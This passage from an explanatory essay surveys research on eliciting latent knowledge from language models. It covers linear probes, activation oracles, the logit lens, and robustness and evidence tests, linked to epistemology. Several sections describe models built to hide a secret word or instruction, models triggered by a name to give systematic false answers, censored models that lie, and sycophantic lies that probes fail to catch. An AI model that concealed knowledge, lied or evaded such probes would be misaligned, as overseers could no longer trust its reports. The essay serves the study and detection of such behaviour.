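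On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. That share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

These results also show limits on what a probe can do in practice. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added correct answers that were missing from the samples, but this requires already having the answers.

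Memorization is an unlikely explanation for the probe's success. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set, and a linear probe cannot store facts about people absent from its training data. They report no random-label control, but one would add little.

A more serious concern is that the probe might detect a feature that accompanies correctness instead of correctness itself. If the researchers had invented the wrong answers for training, the model would have assigned most of them a low probability, and the probe might have learned to detect probability. They therefore used wrong answers that the model had produced. They also trained only on questions that the model could answer, so that the probe would not learn to detect whether the model knew the answer.

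These precautions do not fully separate probability from correctness, because the right training answers were all the model's first choices and the wrong ones came from sampling that was deliberately made more random. But a probe that tracked only probability would have ranked the never-sampled answers near the bottom, whereas the actual probe ranked them first in the 9% of cases.

The probe might also score some answers highly regardless of the question, which is harder to rule out. The added answers were real companies and people taken from a database, while some of the model's wrong answers may have been garbled or invented names. A probe that scored real names higher would rank the added answer highly whatever the question. Adding decoys that are correct answers to other questions of the same type would test for this.

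### Recognition and recall

In the 9% of cases, the researchers supplied the right answer and the probe read the hidden state afterwards. The result therefore concerns recognition, and doesn't show that the answer was present in the model before they supplied it. A student who can't name a book's author may still pick the name from a list, and whether that student knows the author depends on how strictly one defines knowledge.

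One of the external scores tested recognition by asking the model whether a given answer was correct, and it was the best external score in every setting. The 40% gap is what the probe adds to that score, so it isn't simply a gap between recognition and recall. The comparison favors the probe, which learned from 2,000 questions with labeled answers, while the model got a single prompt. The definition also requires the internal score to beat every external score, but the study tried only three, and a better way of asking might narrow the gap.

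In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the earlier study, suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a model can state in some contexts but not others. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually reproduce it when given the passage that preceded it in the original text. They counted a fact as known if the model could usually answer four questions about it, which varied in wording and direction. For example, a question in one direction might be where Oasis played their first gig, and in the other, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

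GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without written reasoning. Nearly all 13 models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but not when the questions were multiple choice. When models built for reasoning could reason before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. These results come from outputs alone, and they show that a model can have knowledge that one prompt misses and another brings out. Calderon and colleagues did not rerun the questions from the earlier study, so they have not shown that a better prompt would work in that study's 9% of cases.

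A small hint can also help a model produce an answer it had missed. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of two or more tokens. However, the hint might let a model guess an answer it doesn't know, just as someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris.

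To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues compared right starts with wrong starts that led to the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. They used questions where the right start was not among the model's top candidates. The models abandoned their original answers about as often after wrong starts as after right ones, but they continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. So the models weakly recognized right answers that they had failed to produce. Llama-3.1 8B was usually still less confident when continuing the right start than when continuing its own wrong one.

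These replies support a modest reading of *Inside-Out*, in which language models hold information about facts that they fail to state, and some of that information becomes usable only when someone supplies all or part of the answer.

### Models trained to err on cue

Nobody can say for certain what an ordinary model knows, so Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained specific knowledge into models. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 fine-tuned models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob's error is to accept a result whose first digit is one too high. Given "37 + 45 = 92", the model answers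 "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob.

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output agree, so the probes might learn to detect either one. They then applied the probes to Bob's prompts, where the two disagree.

Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Early layers contained little useful information. The recommended layer is the earliest one where a probe's AUROC on Alice's prompts, minus 0.5, reaches 95% of its maximum. This rule requires no labels for Bob's prompts, which a real user would not have.

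They report how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three terms are AUROCs. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. It used two hidden states for each question, one with the true option appended and one with the false option. In a harder test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

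The truth was almost fully readable even at the last layer, where a probe trained on correct labels for Bob's own prompts recovered 98.4% of the gap. The difficulty is finding the right direction without those labels, and the methods that try to do so did not solve it. One of them, which looks for a direction where a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one, recovered 54% in the harder test. It recovered only 15% when trained on all the examples, including Bob's.

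This is strong evidence that a probe can read something other than the model's coming output. It also rules out a prior that is the same for every question, which would have an AUROC of 0.5. But it does not rule out an answer that is independent of context. The name "Bob" never makes 37 + 45 equal 92, so a reading could always be right even if it didn't depend on the name. Mallen and colleagues call their finding context-independent knowledge, and they did not design their experiment to show whether the model had weighed the context.

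In some of the datasets, it is also debatable whether the model's output is false. One prompt asks whether Bob thinks a given city is in the Northern hemisphere, and Bob wrongly thinks every city east of Greenwich is. If the city is Sydney, "Yes" correctly reports what Bob thinks, even though Sydney is in the Southern hemisphere.

### Models built to keep a secret

Unlike quirky models, which receive the relevant question in the prompt, newer models hold a fact that is not in the prompt. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to play Taboo, a game in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model had to infer it. Both the logit lens and methods that used only the model's outputs could uncover the word.

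Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used models like this in *Activation Oracles* to test a much more flexible readout. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in plain language. They trained each oracle on about a million examples from an ordinary model, then applied it to versions of that model fine-tuned to hide something. One group of models hid a Taboo word, another denied knowing the user's gender, and a third followed a secret instruction.

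The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used hidden states. On the secret instruction it scored 59% against 52%. It matched or beat the best output-only method on two of the three tasks. It also gave many wrong answers, because its training had not taught it to express uncertainty.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, such as a favorite food, and gave the oracle hidden states from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The low scores may partly reflect limits in how the models being read could use the facts, since those models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts.

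An oracle is far more powerful than a linear probe, and it has its own knowledge of the world. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier readouts of this kind on questions such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly from the text alone, and a trained readout that used hidden states also scored 64%. Such a readout could recover the input text from the hidden states and then answer from its own knowledge. When the readout had learned facts that the model under study had not, it often included them in its answers.

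The Taboo words and fictional people guard against this, since neither the input text nor general knowledge contains the answer. The secret-instruction task offers less protection because the prompt contains the instruction in encoded form. An oracle might reconstruct the encoded text and decipher it without relying on the model's deciphering. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that reconstructed text makes these readouts hard to evaluate.

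### From built models to ordinary ones

Researchers can use models built to conceal a known fact to test whether a method finds knowledge that the output hides. Success on these models doesn't show that an ordinary model knows the right answer when it gives a wrong one, because the ordinary model may never have learned it. Nearly all the tests described here use models that do have the fact, so they measure how often a method misses knowledge but provide little evidence about how often it reports knowledge that doesn't exist. Running each readout on a matching model that never learned the fact would help measure this second kind of error.

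The construction can also make the task easier. Mallen and colleagues trained their models on correct answers for Alice, which may have made the truth easier to read, and a single name triggered the errors. They fine-tuned most of their models with a technique that changes few weights. When they updated all the weights instead, the share that the best method recovered in the harder test fell from 76% to 69%. Ordinary training changes a model in many more ways.

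*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) sets two requirements for models of this kind. The model must still contain the knowledge, since otherwise a method may fail only because there is nothing to find. The knowledge must also stay hidden when researchers try to elicit it, because a method's success reveals little if the knowledge is easy to draw out. Many earlier models fail the second requirement because prompting or further training readily brings out their hidden abilities.

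Censored models come closer to ordinary conditions because nobody built them for these experiments. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Cywiński, 2026) studied Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but occasionally give correct ones. The correct answers are evidence, independent of any probe, that the models have the knowledge. Linear probes trained on unrelated data could help detect the false answers, and those probes are unlikely to have learned the facts from their labels. But asking the censored model to classify its own answers worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. So these models could often recognize their own falsehoods, and showing this didn't require access to their hidden states.

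## Test one: does the reading survive rewording and irrelevant context?

If a reading from a hidden state reflects what a model knows, it should not depend on the question's wording or on unrelated text nearby. To test this, an experimenter changes the wording, format, language or surrounding text while keeping the meaning fixed, then takes the reading again. The added text can be a long conversation or a single irrelevant premise, which may be enough to change a probe's output.

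### Counting the flips

The simplest measure is how often the reading changes:

flip rate = (altered versions whose reading differs from the original reading) / (all altered versions)

Unlike the fall in accuracy, the flip rate can be measured without knowing the right answers. A small fall in accuracy can also hide many flips. Suppose a probe classifies 80 of 100 statements correctly. After each statement is reworded once, 15 readings change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 75%, but the flip rate is 25%.

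The failure rate also depends on the number of rewordings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which tests models' answers instead of their hidden states, counts failures under a single paraphrase and under at least one of five. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of flipping an answer, at least one of five would flip it 41% of the time.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a small example in which Llama-3.2-3B had to count repeated tokens, and the correct answer was 10. With the original instruction, the logit lens gave 10 just before layer 26, but the model answered 14. The instruction was then varied.

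| Instruction | Logit lens before layer 26 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" version | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" version | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" version | 8 | 8 |
| "Simple" version | 8 | 8 |

Three of the four rewordings changed the lens's reading to 8, a flip rate of 75%, so the correct reading depended on the phrasing. If we had tested only the original wording, the model would seem to have latent knowledge of the answer that it failed to output.

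### Typos, translation and Yoda's word order

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran the test with more than 2,000 probes on ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They used a set of simple true and false statements and three question-answering benchmarks, pairing each benchmark question with a right or wrong answer.

They added one to five typos to the text, inserted stray punctuation as often as every five characters, used machine translation to put the text into French and Spanish, and reordered sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also negated statements, which, unlike the other changes, reverses their truth.

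Haller and colleagues wanted to know whether readings get worse as text becomes less like the model's training data. Few developers publish that data, so they used perplexity as a stand-in:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token given the tokens before it))

Here N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. To check perplexity as a stand-in, they used OLMo, whose training data is public, and counted how often six-token sequences from each statement appeared in that data. Statements with higher counts tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.69), and readings also got worse as the counts fell.

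They tried three readouts: a linear probe, a small neural network, and a prompt asking the model whether the statement was correct. They retrained the first two on each altered version of the text. Most earlier studies trained a probe on one kind of text and tested it on another, so a failure might just mean that the probe had learned the wrong direction. Retraining largely rules out that explanation.

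On the original simple statements, all three readouts had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarize this decline as the slope of a line relating AUROC to perplexity, where zero means no decline. The slopes for the neural-network probe varied widely.

| Model | Simple statements | MMLU, a broad exam benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |
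| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |

Neither Gemma slope on MMLU differs clearly from zero, while the largest model declined most steeply. Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but a standardized slope with one predictor cannot be below −1, so they must be on some other scale. The slopes are useful for comparing models, but not for working out how many points a given typo lowers AUROC.

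A flat slope is a good sign only if the probe worked on the unaltered questions. Llama 3.1 8B's slope on virology questions was −0.05, one of the flattest of any subject, but its AUROC before any alteration was only 0.59. Sociology started at an AUROC of 0.80 with a slope of −0.57, and world history started at 0.83 with a slope of −2.04. World history questions were about ten times as long, which may explain part of the difference. Subjects that resembled the training data more closely were not reliably more robust.

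Translation was an exception to the general pattern. It reduced AUROC even though the translated statements had no higher perplexity than the originals.

Haller and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might fail when a question is rephrased. The model may have learned the fact robustly but fail to apply it, which they call brittle performance, or its internal representation may itself depend on the wording, which they call brittle knowledge. They argue that brittle knowledge probably plays a key role, because true and false statements became harder to separate inside the model even for a retrained probe. The decline was about as steep on questions the model answered correctly in their original form.

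The experiment does not fully establish this. For each dataset, the researchers chose the best layer using the original text and read the altered text at the same layer, so a model that needed more layers to interpret a garbled sentence would have looked as if it had lost the fact. Some alterations may also have damaged the meaning, since a typo in a city's name can leave it unclear which city is meant. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that natural paraphrases would be a better test, but say they are hard to produce automatically.

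Two other papers did use paraphrases and got opposite results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found a direction for honesty with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original style. The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions, even when the paraphrase only substituted words. The paper applied the original direction without retraining it, so the hidden states might still have separated the answers along another direction.

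*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that a signal for correctness in Qwen2-7B largely survived changes in wording. Differences between right and wrong answers accounted for 17 times as much variance as differences between versions of the same answer. But these versions only added openings such as "To be precise" to an unchanged answer, which is a much easier test than rewording the answer itself.

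### When a conversation reverses the reading

The surrounding text can have an even larger effect than the wording. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question with "Yes" and then with "No" as its answer, and read the hidden state at the answer. Their margin score adds up the differences across questions:

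margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 for the vacuum question, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative total means the probe now ranks false answers above true ones.

In a first experiment, a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and asked it to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After two examples, the margin turned negative. The probe might have been detecting the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained new probes on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that a direction could succeed only by tracking the facts in both.

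The new probes still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end of each, the probes ranked false answers above true ones on questions about the conversation's topic, but mostly still ranked true answers higher on general science questions. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

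| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, consciousness conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| General facts, chakras conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The chakras result is clearer than the qualia result, because the correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences) is open to dispute. The reversal was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations because each needed its own set of questions.

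### Lost knowledge, an adopted role or a failed probe

The reversal could mean that the model no longer has the information, that it has adopted a role, or that the probe no longer measures truth. The loss can't be permanent, because a conversation does not change the model's weights, and a new conversation starts with the original readings. The information might still be unavailable for the rest of the current conversation, but the margin partly recovered when Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model criticized its own claims about chakras.

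They support the second explanation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched with the speaker. Replaying a conversation that another model had written worked about as well as having the conversation with Gemma itself. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious. It therefore seems to matter whether the model appears to have made the claim in its own voice, since an unusual claim in the text is not enough to produce a full reversal.

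However, a role does not always change the reading. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models the personas of historical figures such as Darwin. They tested false statements that the figure would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each persona raised the scores of these period beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by such claims just 14% of the time. Prompting for a persona also changed what the model said much more than it changed the probe's readings.

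Deeper training had larger effects. Training designed to instill a character raised the reading by about 0.12, and the model then defended the period beliefs 62% of the time. Narrow training on bad medical advice, which can make a model misbehave broadly, raised readings by 0.28 for false statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities.

The two studies used different models and probes, so they don't directly contradict each other. It may matter more that the persona prompts described a character's identity, era and style, while the chakras conversation contained the claims themselves, in the model's voice. A probe that tracked whether an answer fits what the speaker has already said could reverse after such a conversation. It would still rank general science answers correctly, because the conversation gives the speaker no reason to deny them. Training on opposite day rules out a probe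 that simply flips when the model is told to invert every answer, but it doesn't rule out this more selective failure.

One way to find out would be to train a probe on several conversations that each misrepresent a different subject, then test it on another such conversation about a new subject. If the new probe recovered the facts, the hidden states would still contain them and the original probe would have missed them. If it failed, the role might have changed how the model represents truth, although the facts could still be present in a form that a linear probe can't read.

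### One method for every subject

The same ambiguity arises when a probe trained on one subject is tested on another. Herrmann and Levinstein require one decoding method to work across subjects, but that method need not be a single direction at a single layer. A rule that specified where to look for each kind of statement could also count as uniform if it worked for statements outside its training data.

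*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows why such a rule might be needed. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes could separate true from false statements about cities in early to middle layers, but could do the same for arithmetic only in much later layers. Comparing subjects at one fixed layer could therefore make the model appear ignorant of one of them.

Even within one subject, a probe can fail on harder questions. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Its AUROC was only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the hidden states contained information about the longer lists, but along a different direction.

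The truth direction also depended on format. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. A probe trained on plain statements can therefore fail when the question is added, even though a new probe trained with the question would succeed. Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar problem with chat formatting. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on plain text performed at chance on chat-formatted statements at layers 24 to 30, but reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56.

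Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a more optimistic account in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but AUROC fell to about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In the first, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the dataset counted true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. On this second set, a probe that tracked literal truth would have scored near 0 and one that tracked obedience to the instruction near 1, so a score close to 0.5 suggests that the probes tracked neither.

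A probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialized truth directions, and that training on a single subject may fail to find the general one. If so, a probe's failure on a new subject does not show that the model lacks a shared representation of truth. But finding the general direction required labeled examples from every domain, including the lies. Ying and colleagues warn that a new kind of deception could still evade a broadly trained probe.

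### A stuck reading passes

A question-blind prior gets a perfect score on this test. For example, a lens that outputs "positive" for every film review has a flip rate of zero, and its accuracy stays the same as long as the proportion of positive reviews does. By flip rate alone, it would score better than any probe whose output depends on the review and is occasionally wrong.

A context-free answer can also do well on this test. It must stay the same when the content is reworded, so it can fail the rewording half. But it always passes the irrelevant-context half, because no context affects it, including text that changes the correct answer.

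Researchers also need to run a test that changes the evidence, because a low flip rate is informative only if the reading can change when it should.

### Knowing a fact in only one wording

Failing the test does not prove ignorance either. Someone may know that Mark Twain wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* but hesitate when asked whether Samuel Clemens did, because they don't know that Clemens was Twain. A student may know how to state a theorem only in the textbook's words. Most people would credit both with some knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that neither people nor models need perfectly coherent beliefs.

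A failure counts less against knowledge when the new version requires knowing something else. The question about Clemens requires an extra fact, and a Spanish translation requires a second language, so a model could fail either and still know the original fact. A stray comma requires nothing new, so a high flip rate under punctuation changes is stronger evidence that either the knowledge or the readout is tied to surface features of the text.

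*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the pass mark with a score. It pairs a statement P that a model believes with other statements x that the model does not consider false, and probes sentences of the form "Given x, P". The belief's stability is the share of pairings in which its probability stays above the threshold for belief. If that happens in 45 of 50 pairings, the stability is 0.9.

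The paper measured this in 12 models on city locations, medical uses of drugs and definitions of words, then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs that the models had initially held with similar probability, the less stable ones moved more on average in 83.3% of model-subject pairs. Stability across contexts therefore helped predict how a model would respond to pressure when the probability from a single reading could not.

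## Test two: does the reading change when the evidence changes?

The evidence test can detect a stuck reading, which rewording cannot reveal. The experimenter changes something that bears on the answer, for example by replacing a positive film review with a negative one, then checks whether the reading moves in the right direction and further than it does after an irrelevant change.

### Nozick's condition and its critics

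Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition, which explains why a stopped clock cannot give knowledge of the time, is the philosophical model for this test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives his 1981 version, which mentions the method behind the belief:

S knows P by method M only if, were P false, S would not believe P by method M.

Nozick added the method because of a case retold in Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure*. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would believe he was well either way. Yet she seems to know that he is well, because she can see him. If he were ill, she would not come to believe he was well by looking at him.

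The standard objection is that the condition conflicts with a plausible principle called closure, which says that if you know one thing and infer another that follows from it, you know the second too. Suppose you know that you have hands, from which it follows that you are not a handless brain in a vat, fed artificial experiences. If you had lost your hands in an accident, you would have noticed, so your belief that you have hands meets the condition. But if you were a brain in a vat, you would still believe you weren't, so that belief fails the condition. Nozick accepted this result and gave up closure as a universal rule, but many philosophers would rather give up his condition.

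Some everyday knowledge also fails the condition. You leave a glass of iced lemonade on the patio for four hours in 95°F heat, and you know that the ice has melted. If someone had moved the glass to the fridge, you would still think the ice had melted.

A rival condition, safety, requires that you could not easily have been wrong in a similar situation. Its defenders say it preserves closure, though Alspector-Kelly describes cases where it seems not to. A lens that gives "positive" for every film review fails both conditions, so an experimenter can reject it without settling this dispute. But the lemonade case shows that failing the evidence test doesn't prove ignorance.

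### From the condition to an experiment

Nozick's condition concerns changes in the world, but an experimenter can change only the text. Rewriting a film review can change the correct answer to whether the review is positive, because the text settles that question. But rewriting a prompt can't change whether Paris is the capital of France, so the experimenter can only give the model evidence for or against it.

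The condition does not help with arithmetic, because 37 + 45 could not have equaled anything but 82. The experimenter can still ask about 37 + 46 and check whether the reading changes. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard extends safety to necessary truths in a similar way, by requiring that the same method not lead to false beliefs about other propositions.

A model may be able to read a fact in the prompt and also recall it from training. If deleting the relevant sentence from the prompt leaves the reading unchanged, the model may have recalled the fact from training. Questions about invented people or unseen pictures avoid this problem.

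### Adding premises before a statement

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how probes respond to evidence in Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and two versions of OLMo-7b, one trained to follow instructions. They placed premises before a statement, called the hypothesis, and measured how the probability the probe assigned to the hypothesis changed.

The EntailmentBank data comes from grade-school science questions. One asks whether New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in December or June. The premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. The hypothesis gives one of these months as the answer, so the premises support "December" and contradict "June". The other dataset, SNLI, describes pictures that the model cannot see. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" supports "The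 children are wet".

Schouten and colleagues compared several linear probes. They trained one with logistic regression, the usual method. For another, they used the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements as the truth direction. They also used methods that need no truth labels to find a direction along which a statement and its negation mirror each other. They trained each probe twice, once on hypotheses alone and once on hypotheses that followed their premises.

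Their basic measure is the premise effect:

premise effect = p(hypothesis after the premise) − p(hypothesis alone)

The premise effect should be positive when the premise supports the hypothesis and negative when the premise contradicts it. One of the five error scores is the sum of all premise effects with the wrong sign. The other four measure the error that results from altering the premise, as a multiple of the premise effect.

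| Score | Change to the premise | What a consistent reading should do |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Random letters replace the words | Stay where it was without a premise |
| E2 | An unrelated premise replaces it | Stay roughly where it was without a premise |
| E3 | The prompt calls the premise incorrect | Lose the premise effect or reverse it, if the model accepts what the prompt states |
| E4 | The prompt calls the premise incorrect | Match the reading for a premise called correct, if the model relies on its own view of the premise |

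For example, if a real premise raises the probe's probability from 0.50 to 0.70 and random letters raise it to 0.60, E1 is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. A score of 1 means random letters change the probability as much as a real premise does.

The logistic-regression probe for Llama2-7b was most accurate at layer 16 when trained without premises and at layer 18 when trained with them. These are its average probabilities on EntailmentBank.

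| Text before the answer | Right answer, trained without premises | Wrong answer, trained without premises | Right answer, trained with premises | Wrong answer, trained with premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Premises called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With no premises, both probes averaged 0.50. Even the probe trained without premises therefore moved in the right direction, to 0.78 for supported answers and 0.24 for contradicted ones. However, the 0.50 combines right and wrong answers. The model may have learned many of these science facts in training, so the probe's average for right answers could have been above 0.50 before any premise was added. In that case, the premises account for only part of the rise to 0.78.

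### Nonsense that moves the probe

For the probe trained without premises, random letters changed its reading about as much as real evidence did (E1 = 1.04), and unrelated facts changed it nearly as much (E2 = 0.90). An experimenter who saw only the rise from 0.50 to 0.78 would have missed this.

The probe could still be 93% accurate because E1 ignores direction. Random letters don't indicate which answer is right, so their effects may partly cancel across questions, while real premises tend to raise right answers and lower wrong ones. E1 is also an average of ratios, so it gives a lot of weight to questions where the real premise did little. Suppose a real premise moves one question by 0.40 and another by 0.02, and random letters move each by 0.04. The ratios are 0.1 and 2, which average 1.05, even though the real premises moved the probe about five times as far overall.

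The nonsense was not entirely neutral either, because the prompt still labeled each string of random letters "correct", the same word that followed the hypothesis. The probe may have responded to the repetition.

Training with premises present halved E1, to 0.52, and lowered E2 to 0.58. Part of this improvement came from a stronger response to real premises rather than a weaker response to nonsense. The average rise for right answers grew from 0.28 to 0.42, which alone would have cut E1 to roughly 0.7. The new training may also have changed what the probe measures, because once premises are present, a probe can succeed by detecting that a hypothesis follows from the text above it, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

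A larger model also had the problem. For the equivalent probe on Llama2-13b, E1 was 1.80 without premises in training and 0.54 with them. The problem also appeared without a probe, as E1 was 0.96 for the probabilities that Llama2-7b gave to the words "correct" and "incorrect".

The SNLI results show another weakness. When Schouten and colleagues trained the Llama2-7b probe with premises, its average score for supported hypotheses was 0.90 after a description called correct and 0.81 after one called incorrect. The model could not see the picture, so it had no independent evidence for a description that the prompt called incorrect. The probe's output probably depended on how the two sentences were related and very little on the word "incorrect".

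### Whether any layer ignores the evidence

Schouten and colleagues looked for a middle layer that held an answer formed without the context. A probe on such a layer should be accurate, and its output should barely change with the premises. They did not find one. Wherever a probe did better than chance, the premises also affected its output.

This counts against the idea that middle layers hold priors untouched by context. One of the models, Llama2-7b, is also among those in which Halawi and colleagues found overthinking. But the two experiments used very different contexts. One gave the model a premise that states a fact in plain words, and the other gave it 40 mislabeled reviews, from which it had to work out a pattern. The stated fact might affect a layer before the model has worked out the pattern.

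The sensitivity measure is also lenient because it averages the size of the premise effect regardless of direction. A context-free answer that shifted slightly whenever any text preceded it would count as sensitive. Subtracting the effect of an unrelated premise at each layer would make the finding more convincing.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared truth directions with and without context in four models. For each statement, they subtracted the hidden state before a false response from the state before a true one. They did this with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, then measured the angle between the two resulting directions. The directions were almost perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, but they never coincided. When the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training,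 the angle grew again in the later layers of three models.

The angle shows only whether the direction has turned. A passage could move a statement from the true end of the direction to the false end without turning it, so this pattern doesn't establish that the middle layer is context-free.

Adarsh and colleagues used controls that are more informative about the effect of evidence. In Llama's final layer, passages that contradicted the model's memory turned the direction 22 degrees further than random characters did, and 13 degrees further than passages taken from other questions. Passages that agreed with the model's memory turned it 10 degrees less than passages from other questions did. Relevant text therefore did not always have the larger effect, which is reasonable, since evidence that agrees with the model's memory should produce little change.

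Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, applied the logit lens to prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". On average, the lens clearly separated the remembered answer ("Warsaw") from the context answer ("London") only in the second half of the network. It gave no sign of an early stage in which the remembered answer was well ahead before the context had an effect. However, the average could hide early leads for the remembered answer on some questions and for the context answer on others, and the logit lens often fails to decode early layers.

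### The dilemma of false testimony

A sentence in a prompt is a kind of testimony, and it may be false. If a prompt states that London is the capital of Poland, a reading that changes to "London" has responded to evidence, but a reading that stays at "Warsaw" might come from a model that knows the statement is false. We could therefore expect either result from a model that has knowledge.

E3 and E4 correspond to the two sides of this dilemma, and a reading that responds to premises cannot score zero on both. For the Llama2-7b probe trained on EntailmentBank without premises, E3 was 0.21 and E4 was 1.36, so the readings mostly followed what the prompt stated. In OLMo-7b, instruction training strengthened this tendency in later layers. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

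Probability theory offers a compromise, in which the response depends on how reliable the source is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this testimony if the claim is true) / (chance of this testimony if the claim is false)

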